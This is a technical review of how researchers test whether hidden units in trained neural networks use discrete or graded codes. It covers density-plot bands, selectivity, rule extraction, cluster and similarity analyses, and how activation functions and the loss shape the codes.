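Some units have activations that fall into several separate bands, rather than spreading smoothly or taking just two levels. Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) found such units in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* and could interpret almost every band.

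Their network judged 576 short logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". It had to name the type of argument and decide whether it was valid. It had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three outputs. The hidden and output units were value units, whose activation function is a bell curve:

output = exp(−π(x − μ)²),

where x is the summed input and μ is the centre of the curve. A value unit is on when its summed input is close to μ and off when the input is much higher or much lower.

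Berkeley describes the method in *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?*. After training, the researchers froze the weights, presented all 576 arguments again and recorded every hidden activation. For each hidden unit, they drew a jittered density plot with one dot per argument. Each dot's horizontal position shows the unit's activation, and its height is random so that the dots don't cover one another. The researchers marked the bands by eye, then looked in each band for "definite features", which were either input bits that had the same value throughout the band or pairs of input bits that were always equal or always opposite.

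Hidden unit 8 gave the clearest result. It had three bands with 192 arguments each:

| Mean activation | Connective in the first premise |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | or |
| 0.11 | if … then |
| 0.82 | not both … and |

The gap between 0.03 and 0.11 is small, but it separates two connectives. A cut-off at 0.5 would merge them, and a two-component mixture probably would too. The unit's code has three discrete levels, so it is neither near-binary nor continuous.

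Most other units were harder to label. Unit 3 stayed near zero for most arguments, and these had no definite features in common. Its band near 0.99 held arguments in which two pairs of letters matched. The pattern across all ten units was more regular, with every valid argument of the "If A then B; A; therefore B" type falling into the same combination of bands. The features of those bands matched the textbook rule except for the condition that B and the conclusion must both be negated or both unnegated. The training set never required the network to check this condition.

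Part of the banding comes from the inputs. Two input units encoded the connective, and they took only three combinations (01, 11 and 10). So a hidden unit with near-zero weights from all the other inputs can receive only three sums, and it will have at most three bands regardless of its activation function. Bands found with two-valued inputs are weaker evidence about the network than bands found with photographs, whose pixels vary continuously.

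A small band can also appear meaningful by chance. Fourteen input bits allow 14 + 91 = 105 possible definite features, counting single bits and pairs. If the bits were independent and equally often 0 and 1, a band of n arguments would have about 105 × 2^(1−n) of these features by chance. That is about three for a band of six, 0.05 for a band of 12, and practically none for the bands of unit 8.

*Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* reports that value units often show bands and that other kinds of unit sometimes do. The single sigmoid unit with four levels in the experiment by Rumelhart and his co-authors is a small example of the latter. Neither source shows how common bands are in ordinary sigmoid networks.

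A band usually doesn't stand for a whole category either. The same book describes a network with seven hidden value units that learned to classify 144 four-note chords into 12 types. Only four of the 31 bands in its hidden units picked out a single type of chord. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, found the same in a network that answered 312 questions about six identically structured family trees. Two of its six hidden units encoded which family a question was about. The bands of the other four stood for groups of relatives, and only the overlap of several bands identified a person. These units work like the overlapping zones in coarse coding, except that each unit can have more than two levels.

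Berkeley concluded from the logic network that single activations could be close to symbols. Piercey and Dawson objected that few units have bands as clear as those of unit 8. They also argued that even clear bands are not combined by symbolic operations, because the output units sum weighted activations.

### Units that respond to one class

Selectivity measures start from the other end. The researcher picks a class and checks whether a unit's activations separate it from everything else. For a unit that is on for class A, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, use the gap

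selectivity = min(A) − max(not A),

the lowest activation for any member of A minus the highest for any other input. They counted a unit as a local code if the gap exceeded 0.05, and they also accepted units that were off for one class and on for the rest.

This measure depends on how many classes a unit responds to, not how many values it takes. A unit with graded values can therefore pass the test, and a binary unit that is 1 for five classes and 0 for five others fails it.

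Gale and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 patterns in ten classes. Each pattern had 500 bits. Members of a class shared a block of ones, and the remaining bits were random. The output for each class was a pattern of 50 bits, half of them on, so that nothing in the task itself was a local code. All the networks reached 100% accuracy, and usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were local codes. The number depended on the task and the training:

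- It was highest with about 1,000 hidden units and fell in larger layers.
- It rose when each class had fewer examples.
- It fell as the researchers switched off bits in the shared block at random, reaching zero when about 40% were off.
- It dropped to very few when the output had one unit per class.
- It rose from an average of 18 to 74 when dropout, which disables randomly chosen units during training, went from 0 to 90%. Dropout of 20% slightly lowered it.

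The result for one-hot outputs is surprising because one might expect a local output to produce a local hidden layer. Gale and colleagues inferred that local codes are unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep classifier and more likely in the middle and higher layers before it. However, they did not test deep networks in this study, and their patterns contained an obvious shortcut, the shared block.

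A unit that is selective for a class may also have little effect on the network's decisions about that class. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, removed units and measured how much performance on each class dropped. A unit's selectivity for a class was only weakly related to its importance for that class, and the class a unit mattered to most was rarely the one it was most selective for. Martin also compared several selectivity measures and found that the common ones give values bunched near the bottom or the top of their scale, which helps to explain why studies using different measures have disagreed. Histograms do not show a unit's importance either, since even a perfectly two-valued unit has no effect if its outgoing weights are zero.

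### Rules that need units to be on or off

Early attempts to extract readable rules from networks assumed a near-binary code. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) explicitly assume that every unit's activation is near one or near zero. Each connection then contributes either its full weight or nothing, so extracting rules means finding which sets of active inputs push a unit's total input above its threshold.

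Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* gives an example of how averaging similar weights can reduce a unit to a simple rule. Unit Z has a threshold of 10.9 and seven inputs. After averaging, inputs A, C and F have a weight of 6.1 each, and the other four have 1.1 each. One large weight plus all four small ones totals 10.5, which is below the threshold, but two large weights total 12.2, which is enough. The small weights therefore never affect the result, and Z is on if at least two of A, C and F are on.

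The rule fails if the inputs are graded. Suppose A and C are 0.6 and the other inputs are zero. With a cut-off at 0.5, two of the three are on, so the rule predicts Z is on. But the actual sum is 2 × 0.6 × 6.1 = 7.3, and Z is off.

The assumption makes the list of cases to check finite, but a unit with n inputs still has 2ⁿ possible sets of active inputs, so Towell and Shavlik grouped similar weights before searching. They also retrained the thresholds with a steeper sigmoid, which pushed the units' outputs closer to 0 or 1. On two DNA-sequence tasks, the resulting rules classified new examples at least as accurately as the networks did.

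That success does not show that trained networks are near-binary in general. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from a set of rules, with a unit for each term, and then trained them. They found that the units stayed close to on or off, but reported that networks with random starting configurations violate the method's assumptions. Thrun similarly objected that single hidden units in a distributed code typically do not stand for clear logical entities, so a rule about one unit may have nothing to describe.

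A later approach kept the graded activations and cut them into intervals. Gunay's software, built for the banding method, lets the user place separators along a density plot. It then groups the inputs whose activations fall in the same interval and searches each group for common properties. Intervals also fix the problem in the example above. If A and C both lie between 0.55 and 0.65 and the other inputs are at zero, the sum lies between 6.7 and 7.9, so Z is certainly off. If they lie between 0.8 and 1, the sum lies between 9.8 and 12.2, and a safe rule about Z needs a narrower interval. A few intervals are enough for a banded unit, but a smoothly graded one needs more intervals as the required precision increases, and eventually there are so many rules that they are no easier to read than the weights.

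### Clusters and directions in a whole layer

The same on/off reading can test a whole layer. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) records which ReLU units are active for each input and counts the distinct patterns. Its networks had between one and ten hidden layers of 100 units and learned to classify 55,000 images of handwritten digits. In the first layer, nearly every image had its own pattern. In the last few layers of the deeper networks, only one or two patterns remained for each class. Late layers therefore sort images into classes by which units are active, but the count doesn't measure how strongly those units are active.

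Cluster analysis computes the distance between every pair of full activation vectors, joins the closest pair into a cluster, and repeats this until all the vectors belong to one tree. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* applied it to a network with 300 sigmoid hidden units that had learned to pronounce 2,998 English words. The tree separated vowels from consonants, but it grouped "give" with words such as "gibe" and "pint" with words such as "tint", although the network pronounced all four correctly.

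The distances treated all 300 units alike, whereas the output units weight some heavily and ignore others. The points were also nearly equidistant, with an average distance of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8 among 72 words containing the letter "i". The tree would be the same whether a distance of 3.8 came from a near-binary code, in which about 14 units switch fully from off to on, or from a graded one, in which all 300 units shift by 0.22.

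Principal component analysis looks for directions instead of clusters. The first component is the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used it on a network that predicted the next word in sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The network read one word at a time, with its hidden activations from the previous step as extra input. Each word was a one-hot vector, so nothing in the input marked nouns, verbs or plurals. The components showed that the hidden layer encoded grammatical relations and the nesting of clauses.

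This is good evidence of a distributed code, but it doesn't show whether the code is graded or near-binary, because each component is a weighted sum over many units. A sum of many two-valued units can take enough different values to look continuous. Components are also ranked by variance, which need not match their importance for the output. In Bullinaria's network, the first three components accounted for only 24% of the variance, and "give" was still in the wrong group.

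Bullinaria showed that discriminant analysis, which Wiles and Ollila used to separate chosen groups of scenes, can easily mislead. With 160 words in a space of 300 dimensions, the analysis perfectly separated long from short "i" sounds, but it also perfectly separated randomly chosen groups. With all 511 relevant training examples, the share of variation between groups was 0.98 for the real groups and still 0.61 for random ones. The direction the analysis found also misclassified new words that the network could pronounce. The danger is smaller with Wiles and Ollila's 100 scenes in 20 dimensions, but a comparison with random groups is worth making in any such study.

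### The same distances from different units

Other methods discard the coordinates. Representational similarity analysis tabulates the similarity between a layer's activation vectors for each pair of inputs, then compares this table with the corresponding one for another layer, another network or a brain. If the similarity measure is the dot product, the table is called a kernel, with entries Kᵢⱼ = hᵢ·hⱼ, where hᵢ is the activation vector for input i. Researchers can use these tables to compare networks whose units differ in number or order, but very different codes can produce the same table.

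Take two units whose activations form the corners of a unit square, and rotate the square by 30° around the origin:

| Original activations | Activations after rotation |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| (1, 1) | (0.37, 1.37) |

After the rotation, the first unit takes four values instead of two: 0, 0.87, −0.5 and 0.37, so its histogram no longer looks binary. As with the rotated letter cube, every distance and dot product stays the same. For a rotation matrix R, (Rhᵢ)·(Rhⱼ) = hᵢᵀRᵀRhⱼ = hᵢ·hⱼ, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Adjusting the next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so the network's output need not change. Principal components cannot recover the original axes, because the corners of a square vary equally in every direction.

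A kernel can also hide how many units represent each class. Suppose a layer has to represent four classes, A to D. A local code uses four units, one for each class. Another code uses six units, one for each pair of classes:

| Class | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

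Half the layer is now active for every class, and no unit is selective for any one of them. The squared distance between any two classes is 2 in the local code and 4 in the six-unit code. If each unit's mean activation is subtracted first, as is common in kernel comparisons, the six-unit code's kernel is exactly twice the local code's. The codes still differ in how they respond to the loss of a unit, as in the word network of Hinton and colleagues, because the loss leaves a class with no active unit only in the local code.

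On a strict spatial account, a table of distances describes a code completely, because two codes with the same distances are the same code. Anyone who relies only on measures computed from such a table has therefore assumed the spatial account instead of testing it.

To tell such codes apart, a researcher has to examine individual units. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024) identifies a layer's code from the distribution of a unit's activations given its output weights. For linear networks, this distribution is a bell curve whose centre depends on those weights, so the code is graded. Including the output weights also reduces the risk of interpreting units that don't affect the network's output.

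Another test compares histograms of a layer's activations along its unit axes with histograms along random directions. Mixing 500 independent two-valued units in random proportions gives something close to a bell curve, so a layer whose histograms have two peaks along the unit axes but one along random directions has a code aligned with its units. If the histograms look alike, the units are not special, although the features may still lie along other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) presents a method for measuring this kind of alignment.

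Researchers disagree about how often features line up with units. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 units of the image classifier ResNet-50 with directions learned from the activations of whole layers. The 560 participants saw images that strongly activated a unit or a direction, then chose which of two other images belonged with them. They did better with the learned directions, especially in the deepest layers, and removing a direction changed the network's output more than removing a unit. By contrast, *Bag of Dims* argues that the individual dimensions of transformers already encode features, which a researcher can read by counting the dimensions that have the expected sign.

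Neither result establishes a near-binary code. Colin and colleagues measured how easily people recognise a feature, and their result is compatible with any degree of activation. Counting signs can succeed even when every dimension is graded. Suppose a feature shifts each of 2,560 independent, bell-shaped dimensions by a fifth of a standard deviation in a known direction. Each dimension has the expected sign 58% of the time, and its histogram still has a single peak. But across the layer, about 1,483 dimensions match, compared with 1,280 by chance, a difference of eight standard deviations. To find out whether the sizes of the activations matter, researchers have to change them and observe the output.

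| Test | What it detects | What it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram or density plot | Separate levels in one unit's activations | Features that run diagonally across units | Two-valued inputs create bands; a sigmoid can turn one broad peak into two |
| Two-Gaussian mixture | Two narrow, well-separated levels | Third and further levels | It splits even a flat distribution; two classes can be enough to give two peaks |
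| Definite features of a band | Properties shared by the inputs in the band | Features that only several units together encode | Small bands share properties by chance |
| Class selectivity | A unit that separates one class from the rest | Two-valued units shared by several classes | With few samples, exceptions go unseen; the network may ignore the unit |
| Rule extraction | Combinations of inputs that switch a unit on | Information in intermediate values | It assumes the on/off code it appears to find |
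| Count of on/off patterns | Inputs that activate the same units | Differences in strength | With few inputs, the number of patterns is too low |
| Cluster analysis | Groups of nearby activation vectors | Whether many units changed slightly or a few changed fully | It gives units that the network ignores the same weight as the rest |
| Principal components | Directions with the most variation | Low-variance directions that affect the output | Sums of two-valued units look continuous |
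| Discriminant analysis | Directions that separate chosen groups | Groups the researcher did not think of | With fewer samples than dimensions, it separates random groups |
| Similarity tables and kernels | Matching geometry in two layers | Rotation, and how many units represent each class | Similar inputs can make unrelated layers look alike |
| Comparison with random rotations | Alignment between the code and the units | Features along other directions | Two-valued inputs copied into the layer look like learned features |

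## How does the activation function shape the code?

Rumelhart and his co-authors suspected that the sigmoid pushed their hidden units towards 0 or 1. Testing this requires changing the activation function while keeping the task the same, as van Meegen and Sompolinsky did for classifiers in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). On the same kind of task, linear units all responded to every class to varying degrees, sigmoidal units formed large groups whose members switched on for the same classes, and ReLU networks relied on a few very active units.

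### Forcing the hidden layer to learn

Each network has N units per hidden layer and one output per class. Output r for an input x is

f_r(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢʳ φ(zᵢ(x)),

where zᵢ(x) is the summed input to unit i of the last hidden layer, φ is the activation function, and aᵢʳ is the readout weight from unit i to output r.

Scaling the output by 1/N forces the hidden layer to learn features of the task. Suppose 500 units have activations and readout weights of size about 1 with random signs. The products of activation and weight mostly cancel, which leaves a sum of about √500 ≈ 22. Dividing by √N, the other common choice, gives an output of about 1, so random features can fit the targets with only tiny changes to the hidden layer. Dividing by N gives only about 0.04. To reach a target of 1, the products must average 1, which requires the activations to line up with the readout weights.

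The network could get around this by making its readout weights much larger. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky prevent that with a penalty on large readout weights that grows with the number of training examples, P.

Instead of following single training runs, they studied the whole range of weights that fit the data. They gave each setting of the weights, Θ, the probability

P(Θ) ∝ exp(−L(Θ)/T) × P₀(Θ).

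L(Θ) is half the summed squared error on the training examples, and P₀ is a bell-curve prior that favours small weights. The temperature T sets how much error is tolerable. As T approaches zero, only weights that fit every training example remain, and the prior determines which of these are most probable. Sampling from this distribution is like training for a very long time with added noise and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The theory applies in the limit where N and P both grow without bound. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky compared it with sampled networks, most with 100 to 500 units per layer.

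A unit's code is the subset of classes that activate it. In a problem with classes 0, 1 and 2, a unit with the code 1-1-0 is on for classes 0 and 1 and off for class 2. A layer's coding scheme is the collection of its units' codes.

Their toy task has three classes. Half the inputs are randomly assigned to class 0 and a quarter to each of the other two. All the inputs are at right angles to one another, so, as in the encoder task, the inputs themselves contain no groups. The target is 1 for the correct class and a lower value, y₋, for the other two.

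### Linear units share every class

With linear units, φ(z) = z, the readout weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. A unit's average activation for a class is proportional to its readout weight for that class, at least when y₋ = 0. The weights vary continuously from unit to unit, so the responses do too. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this an analog code.

For one hidden layer, the formulas give the readout weights a variance of about 0.71 for class 0 and 0.5 for the other classes. A unit's average activation for a class is its readout weight for that class divided by the class's variance. For example, a unit with readout weights of 0.71, −0.5 and 0.1 for classes 0, 1 and 2 has average activations of 1.0, −1.0 and 0.2. The code is graded because the intermediate value of 0.2 distinguishes class 2 from the other two classes.

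The activations also fluctuate around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so this unit alone could not classify an input reliably. The output is accurate because it averages over the whole layer. For the correct class, each unit contributes its squared readout weight divided by the variance, which averages 1. For an absent class, each unit contributes a product of two independent weights, which averages 0.

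Averaged over the sampled weights, a network that learns these features makes the same predictions as one that divides by √N and relies on random features. Its test error is lower only because its predictions vary less from one sample of weights to another.

### Sigmoidal units form groups

The sigmoidal networks used an activation function that rises from 0 to 1. Their readout weights took only a few distinct values instead of following a bell curve, and all units with the same readout weights had the same code. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this a redundant code because a large share of the layer's units have each code.

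With 500 units, 500 training inputs and y₋ = 0.5, the network had four codes: 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 and, in a small fraction of units, 1-1-1. Lowering y₋ changed the set:

| Target for absent classes | Codes in the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, 1-1-1 |

The scheme at 0.4 is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a third of the units have each code, and every unit outputs exactly 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Let each unit's readout weight be 1.5 for the two classes in its code and −0.3 for the third. An input from class 0 switches on the 1-1-0 and 1-0-1 units, and the outputs are:

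- class 0: (1.5 + 1.5)/3 = 1
- class 1: (1.5 − 0.3)/3 = 0.4
- class 2: (−0.3 + 1.5)/3 = 0.4

Units that respond to several classes probably become more useful as y₋ rises because the sum of the three output targets also rises, from 1.2 at y₋ = 0.1 to 2 at y₋ = 0.5. A unit with the code 1-1-1 cannot tell the classes apart, but it can raise all the outputs at once. At y₋ = 0.5, the theory also allows solutions with only three codes, but they are less probable than the one with four.

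The activations are only roughly two-valued. Units with the same code have clearly different averages for the classes that switch them on and off, but noise in the sampling scatters individual activations around these averages, however large the network and dataset become. When van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained a network of this kind without noise, the same codes appeared without the scatter, although some starting weights left a few units with a different code.

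Too much noise prevents the codes from forming. The networks had no code at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.08. At 0.07 a code appeared in some of the units, and at 0.01 the layer had the same coding scheme as at 0.0001, the temperature of the main experiments.

### How units come to have different codes

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the probability distribution over weights is symmetric across units. In a linear network, sampling makes this symmetry visible, because each unit's readout weights move over the whole bell curve. In the last layer of a sigmoidal network, however, a unit that starts with the code 1-1-0 keeps it for as long as the sampling continues. The distribution is still symmetric, but the units in any one network have different, lasting roles, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking.

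It happens because the sigmoid has a maximum. For one unit with readout weights a, the probability is proportional to exp(−P × E(a)), with

E(a) = |a|²/2 − G(a).

The first term is the penalty on large weights, and G(a) measures how much the unit helps to fit the targets. For a linear unit, both grow with the square of the weights and almost cancel, leaving a single shallow valley around zero. A sigmoidal unit's activation can't exceed 1, so G eventually grows at most linearly with the weights. Subtracting it from the penalty can create several separate valleys, one for each code.

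The factor P makes the barriers between these valleys very hard to cross. With 500 training examples, weights for which E is 0.05 above its minimum are e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times less probable than weights at the minimum. Several codes can therefore coexist only if their valleys are almost equally deep. The fit to the data keeps the depths nearly equal, because if too few units had a certain code, the outputs would miss their targets and the error would deepen that code's valley.

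In a sigmoidal network with two hidden layers, the units of the first layer also had codes, but individual units switched from one code to another during sampling. The layer's set of codes stayed the same, so the layer looked the same at the end as at the start once the units were reordered. A researcher who labelled individual units would have to relabel them as they switched codes.

### A few ReLU units carry the classes

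On the toy task with y₋ = −0.5, a ReLU network with one hidden layer had three outlier units, one for each class. Each was strongly active for its own class and silent for the others, with a positive readout weight for its own class and negative weights for the others. The remaining 497 units all had the same small readout weights and carried almost no information about the class. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this a sparse code, and the outliers within it are a local code.

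The difference from the sigmoidal network comes from how much the penalty on squared weights grows when a single unit produces the whole output. With 500 units, the products of activation and readout weight have to add up to 500 for an output of 1. If 250 sigmoidal units are fully on, each needs a readout weight of 2, and the squared weights add up to 1,000. A single sigmoidal unit can't output more than 1, so it would need a readout weight of 500, with a square of 250,000, and the penalty therefore strongly favours using many units.

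A ReLU unit's activation has no maximum, and it doubles when the unit's incoming weights double. One unit can therefore produce an output of 500 with an activation and a readout weight of about 22.4 each, since 22.4² ≈ 500. If the sum of the squares of these numbers serves as a rough penalty, the penalty is 1,000. It is also 1,000 if 500 units share the work, each with an activation and a readout weight of 1. Using one unit instead of many adds no penalty in a ReLU network, although this alone does not explain why training produces the sparse solution.

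Noise seems to matter more for this result than for the sigmoidal one. During sampling, many units carried class information at first, and the code became sparser over time. Without noise, training stopped at a less sparse code from every starting point that van Meegen and Sompolinsky tried, probably because it got stuck in local minima. Ordinary training may therefore not reach the extreme of one unit per class.

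In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, each hidden layer had three outlier units, which kept their codes throughout sampling. The other units in the second layer also carried weak information about the classes. The theory covers only one hidden layer of ReLU units, so only the simulations support this result.

### From toy inputs to images

Real images resemble one another, so they are a better test of whether the codes carry over to new inputs. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks on 100 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 from the MNIST dataset. All three kinds of code appeared and carried over to test images, although the sigmoidal code broke down on some of them. The ReLU network again had one outlier per digit.

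In the sigmoidal network, the summed inputs varied considerably between images of the same digit, but little of this variation remained in the activations because the sigmoid was close to its limits. The two activation levels therefore came partly from the sigmoid itself, which can turn a single broad peak into a two-peaked histogram.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories. A sigmoidal network trained on 100 greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs from three categories had as clear a code on its training images as the digit network did, but on test images the code disappeared and the network's predictions were almost random. A larger network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on all 50,000 training photographs, reached 45% accuracy on the ten categories, and its codes carried over to test images to varying degrees. A clean on/off pattern on the training set can therefore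 reflect memorised labels, so histograms should include inputs that the network did not train on.

It is also unclear how often such codes occur in ordinary networks. To explain why earlier studies had not reported them, van Meegen and Sompolinsky noted that their training differed from standard training in its added noise and in a penalty that grows with the dataset. Codes also formed without noise, so the researchers concluded that the penalty seems crucial, and as far as they knew it is not common in practice. In the sigmoidal toy network, the penalty on a squared readout weight was 500 times that on a squared hidden weight, and with 50,000 training examples the ratio would be 50,000.

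### Functions with and without preferred axes

In a linear layer, the weights can undo any rotation of the activations without raising the penalty, so a code aligned with individual units is no more probable than any rotated version of it. A nonlinear activation function such as a sigmoid removes this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately.

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, separated the two differences by comparing ordinary tanh with an "isotropic" tanh, which is curved but has no preferred axes. Ordinary tanh acts on each entry of the activation vector. Isotropic tanh shortens the vector as a whole and keeps its direction:

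f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) × x/‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector. The two functions agree along the unit axes but not between them. Ordinary tanh turns the vector (1, 3) into about (0.76, 1.00), which moves its direction from 72° to 53° from the first axis. Isotropic tanh turns it into about (0.32, 0.95), still at 72°.

Bird describes the difference in terms of symmetry. Rotating a vector before applying isotropic tanh gives the same result as rotating it afterward. Ordinary tanh has this property only for transformations that reorder the units or flip their signs. Some directions are therefore more useful to the network than others, and reordering the units or flipping their signs turns each useful direction into an equivalent one. Bird predicted that training would crowd activation vectors into these directions.

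This could happen through the gradients. Ordinary tanh multiplies each entry of the gradient by the slope of the curve at that unit. At (1, 3), the slopes are 0.42 and 0.01, so a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.42, 0.01) and moves the activation vector almost entirely along the first axis. The isotropic function also changes the gradient's direction, but only relative to the activation vector, so the change doesn't depend on the unit axes.

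### Beams and rings in an autoencoder

Bird trained autoencoders to reconstruct CIFAR photographs through layers of 18, 24 or 32 units. Bird used no class labels, because targets with one output per class would themselves favour certain axes. In most tests, Bird studied the first hidden layer before any activation function was applied. The values there were unbounded, so the limits of tanh could not have created any clusters directly.

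To look for alignment with the unit axes, Bird projected the activation vectors onto the plane spanned by each pair of axes. Bird kept only projections with more than 75% of the original vector's length, then overlaid the planes in a single density plot. Vectors along the unit axes form horizontal and vertical beams in this plot, and vectors spread evenly over all directions form a ring.

In the main experiment, with 18 units, all five networks with ordinary tanh developed narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them. The five with isotropic tanh produced smoother, rounder distributions. Deeper networks with isotropic tanh sometimes formed clusters, mostly away from the axes, and Bird attributes these clusters to the task.

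The lack of alignment in the isotropic networks follows from the mathematics. Their activation function, starting weights and training method have no preferred axes, so nothing in training can single out the unit basis. The experiment also shows that ordinary tanh does produce alignment, even in a layer that comes before the function.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, also produced beams. With standardised images, the beams in the first hidden layer usually ran in opposite directions along a single diagonal. Bird links this to the function's symmetry, which allows reordering the units but not flipping their signs. A modified leaky ReLU that also allowed sign flips often gave beams along the axes, much like tanh. This supports the view that the symmetry matters more than the function's exact shape.

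The evidence comes from plots, which can mislead. Each axis belongs to 17 of the 153 planes in an 18-unit layer, so a vector along an axis appears 17 times in the plot. Bird reports that the number of counted projections rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training with ordinary tanh, and concludes that a great majority of the vectors were aligned. However, about 12,000 vectors along the axes could produce 200,000 projections, and the training set has 50,000 images. The method also misses vectors that run diagonally across many units, since a vector spread equally over all 18 keeps only a third of its length in any one plane.

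Bird tested the method on random data and found that it can produce faint alignments by chance. Pixel values between 0 and 1 can also create false diagonal clusters, but standardising each pixel mostly removes them. The beams from ordinary tanh were much stronger than these artefacts and remained after standardisation.

The isotropic networks usually reconstructed images better. On standardised CIFAR images, isotropic tanh had a lower test error than ordinary tanh at every width and depth. On standardised MNIST images, it did better in every case but one. Results without standardisation were mixed, and ordinary tanh had the lowest error in one comparison with 32 units.

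This doesn't show that clustering causes the errors. Ordinary tanh turns (3, 4) into about (0.995, 0.999), which almost erases the difference between the two values, whereas isotropic tanh preserves their ratio. Isotropic tanh may reconstruct images better because it discards less information, and the beams may be only a side effect. In the ordinary networks, the error fell as the layers became wider, even though the beams became sharper. But wider networks also have more capacity, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either. A fairer test would compare more and less clustered networks with the same activation function and width.

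### Does the task or the architecture make a code discrete?

"Discrete" means two different things in these studies. In the sigmoidal classifiers, each unit's activations gather around two levels. In Bird's autoencoders, the activation vectors gather in beams along a few directions but vary in length. A unit whose axis lies along a beam may be near zero for most images and take many different values for the rest. The beams are therefore evidence that the code lines up with the unit basis, but not that it is near-binary.

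In the classifiers, inputs form only a few groups because the task gives each class one target. Even a linear layer therefore has one average activation vector per class. The dot products between inputs have a similar pattern in all three kinds of network. The activation function determines whether individual units represent this pattern through graded activations, in large groups, or through a few outliers. The class averages in the sigmoidal and ReLU networks have the same even spacing as in neural collapse, the late-training state in which the last-layer activations of each class converge on their mean. But neural collapse fixes the arrangement only up to a rotation, so it doesn't determine what any single unit does.

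The task still affects the details of the code. Raising the target for absent classes from 0.1 to 0.5 changed which codes appeared, even with the same inputs, classes and activation function. The codes did little for accuracy. In all three kinds of network, test error was lower than with random features mainly because predictions varied less between samples of weights. An on/off code in a trained classifier is therefore weak evidence that the task required one.

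In models of brain circuits, too, networks trained on two-way classification develop category selectivity that depends on details such as the activation function, according to the journal eLife's evaluation of *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*.

In language models, the symmetry argument's predictions are more definite for some parts than for others. GELU acts on each hidden unit of a feed-forward layer separately, so the axes of these units are special in the same way as those of tanh units. The residual stream reaches these units only through a weight matrix, which can mix its entries freely, so GELU doesn't make the stream's axes special. Other components still could, and Bird considers transformers the hardest architecture to make predictions for because they combine many operations with different symmetries.

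## How do the loss, penalties and noise drive activations towards two values?

The activation function limits a unit's range, but the unit approaches those limits only when the sum of its inputs is large. The size of this sum depends on the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), any penalties added to the loss, and noise.

### Saturation

A sigmoid unit saturates when its output is so close to 0 or 1 that changes in its summed input hardly alter it. Suppose a unit has a single weight w, and its input is +1 for one class and −1 for the other:

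| w | Output for +1 | Output for −1 | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The last column gives the cross-entropy loss if this unit is the network's output. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It keeps falling as w grows but never reaches zero, so no finite weight minimizes it.

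The same is true of any data that a flat boundary can separate. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights of a linear classifier after t steps of gradient descent are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a summed input of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights therefore settles while their length keeps growing, though slowly. Leaving the remainder aside, the examples nearest the boundary have a summed input of about 7 after 1,000 steps and only 14 after a million.

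This theorem applies to the weights into an output, and the loss affects hidden units less directly. Larger incoming weights move a hidden unit's two outputs apart, which helps the next layer separate the classes. In the table, the gap between the outputs grows from 0.46 at w = 1 to 0.99 at w = 5. By then the gap can hardly grow further, and the slope of the sigmoid, which scales the gradient for the incoming weights, has fallen from 0.20 to 0.007. Cross-entropy can therefore bring hidden units close to their limits, but further reductions in the loss have to come mainly from larger output weights.

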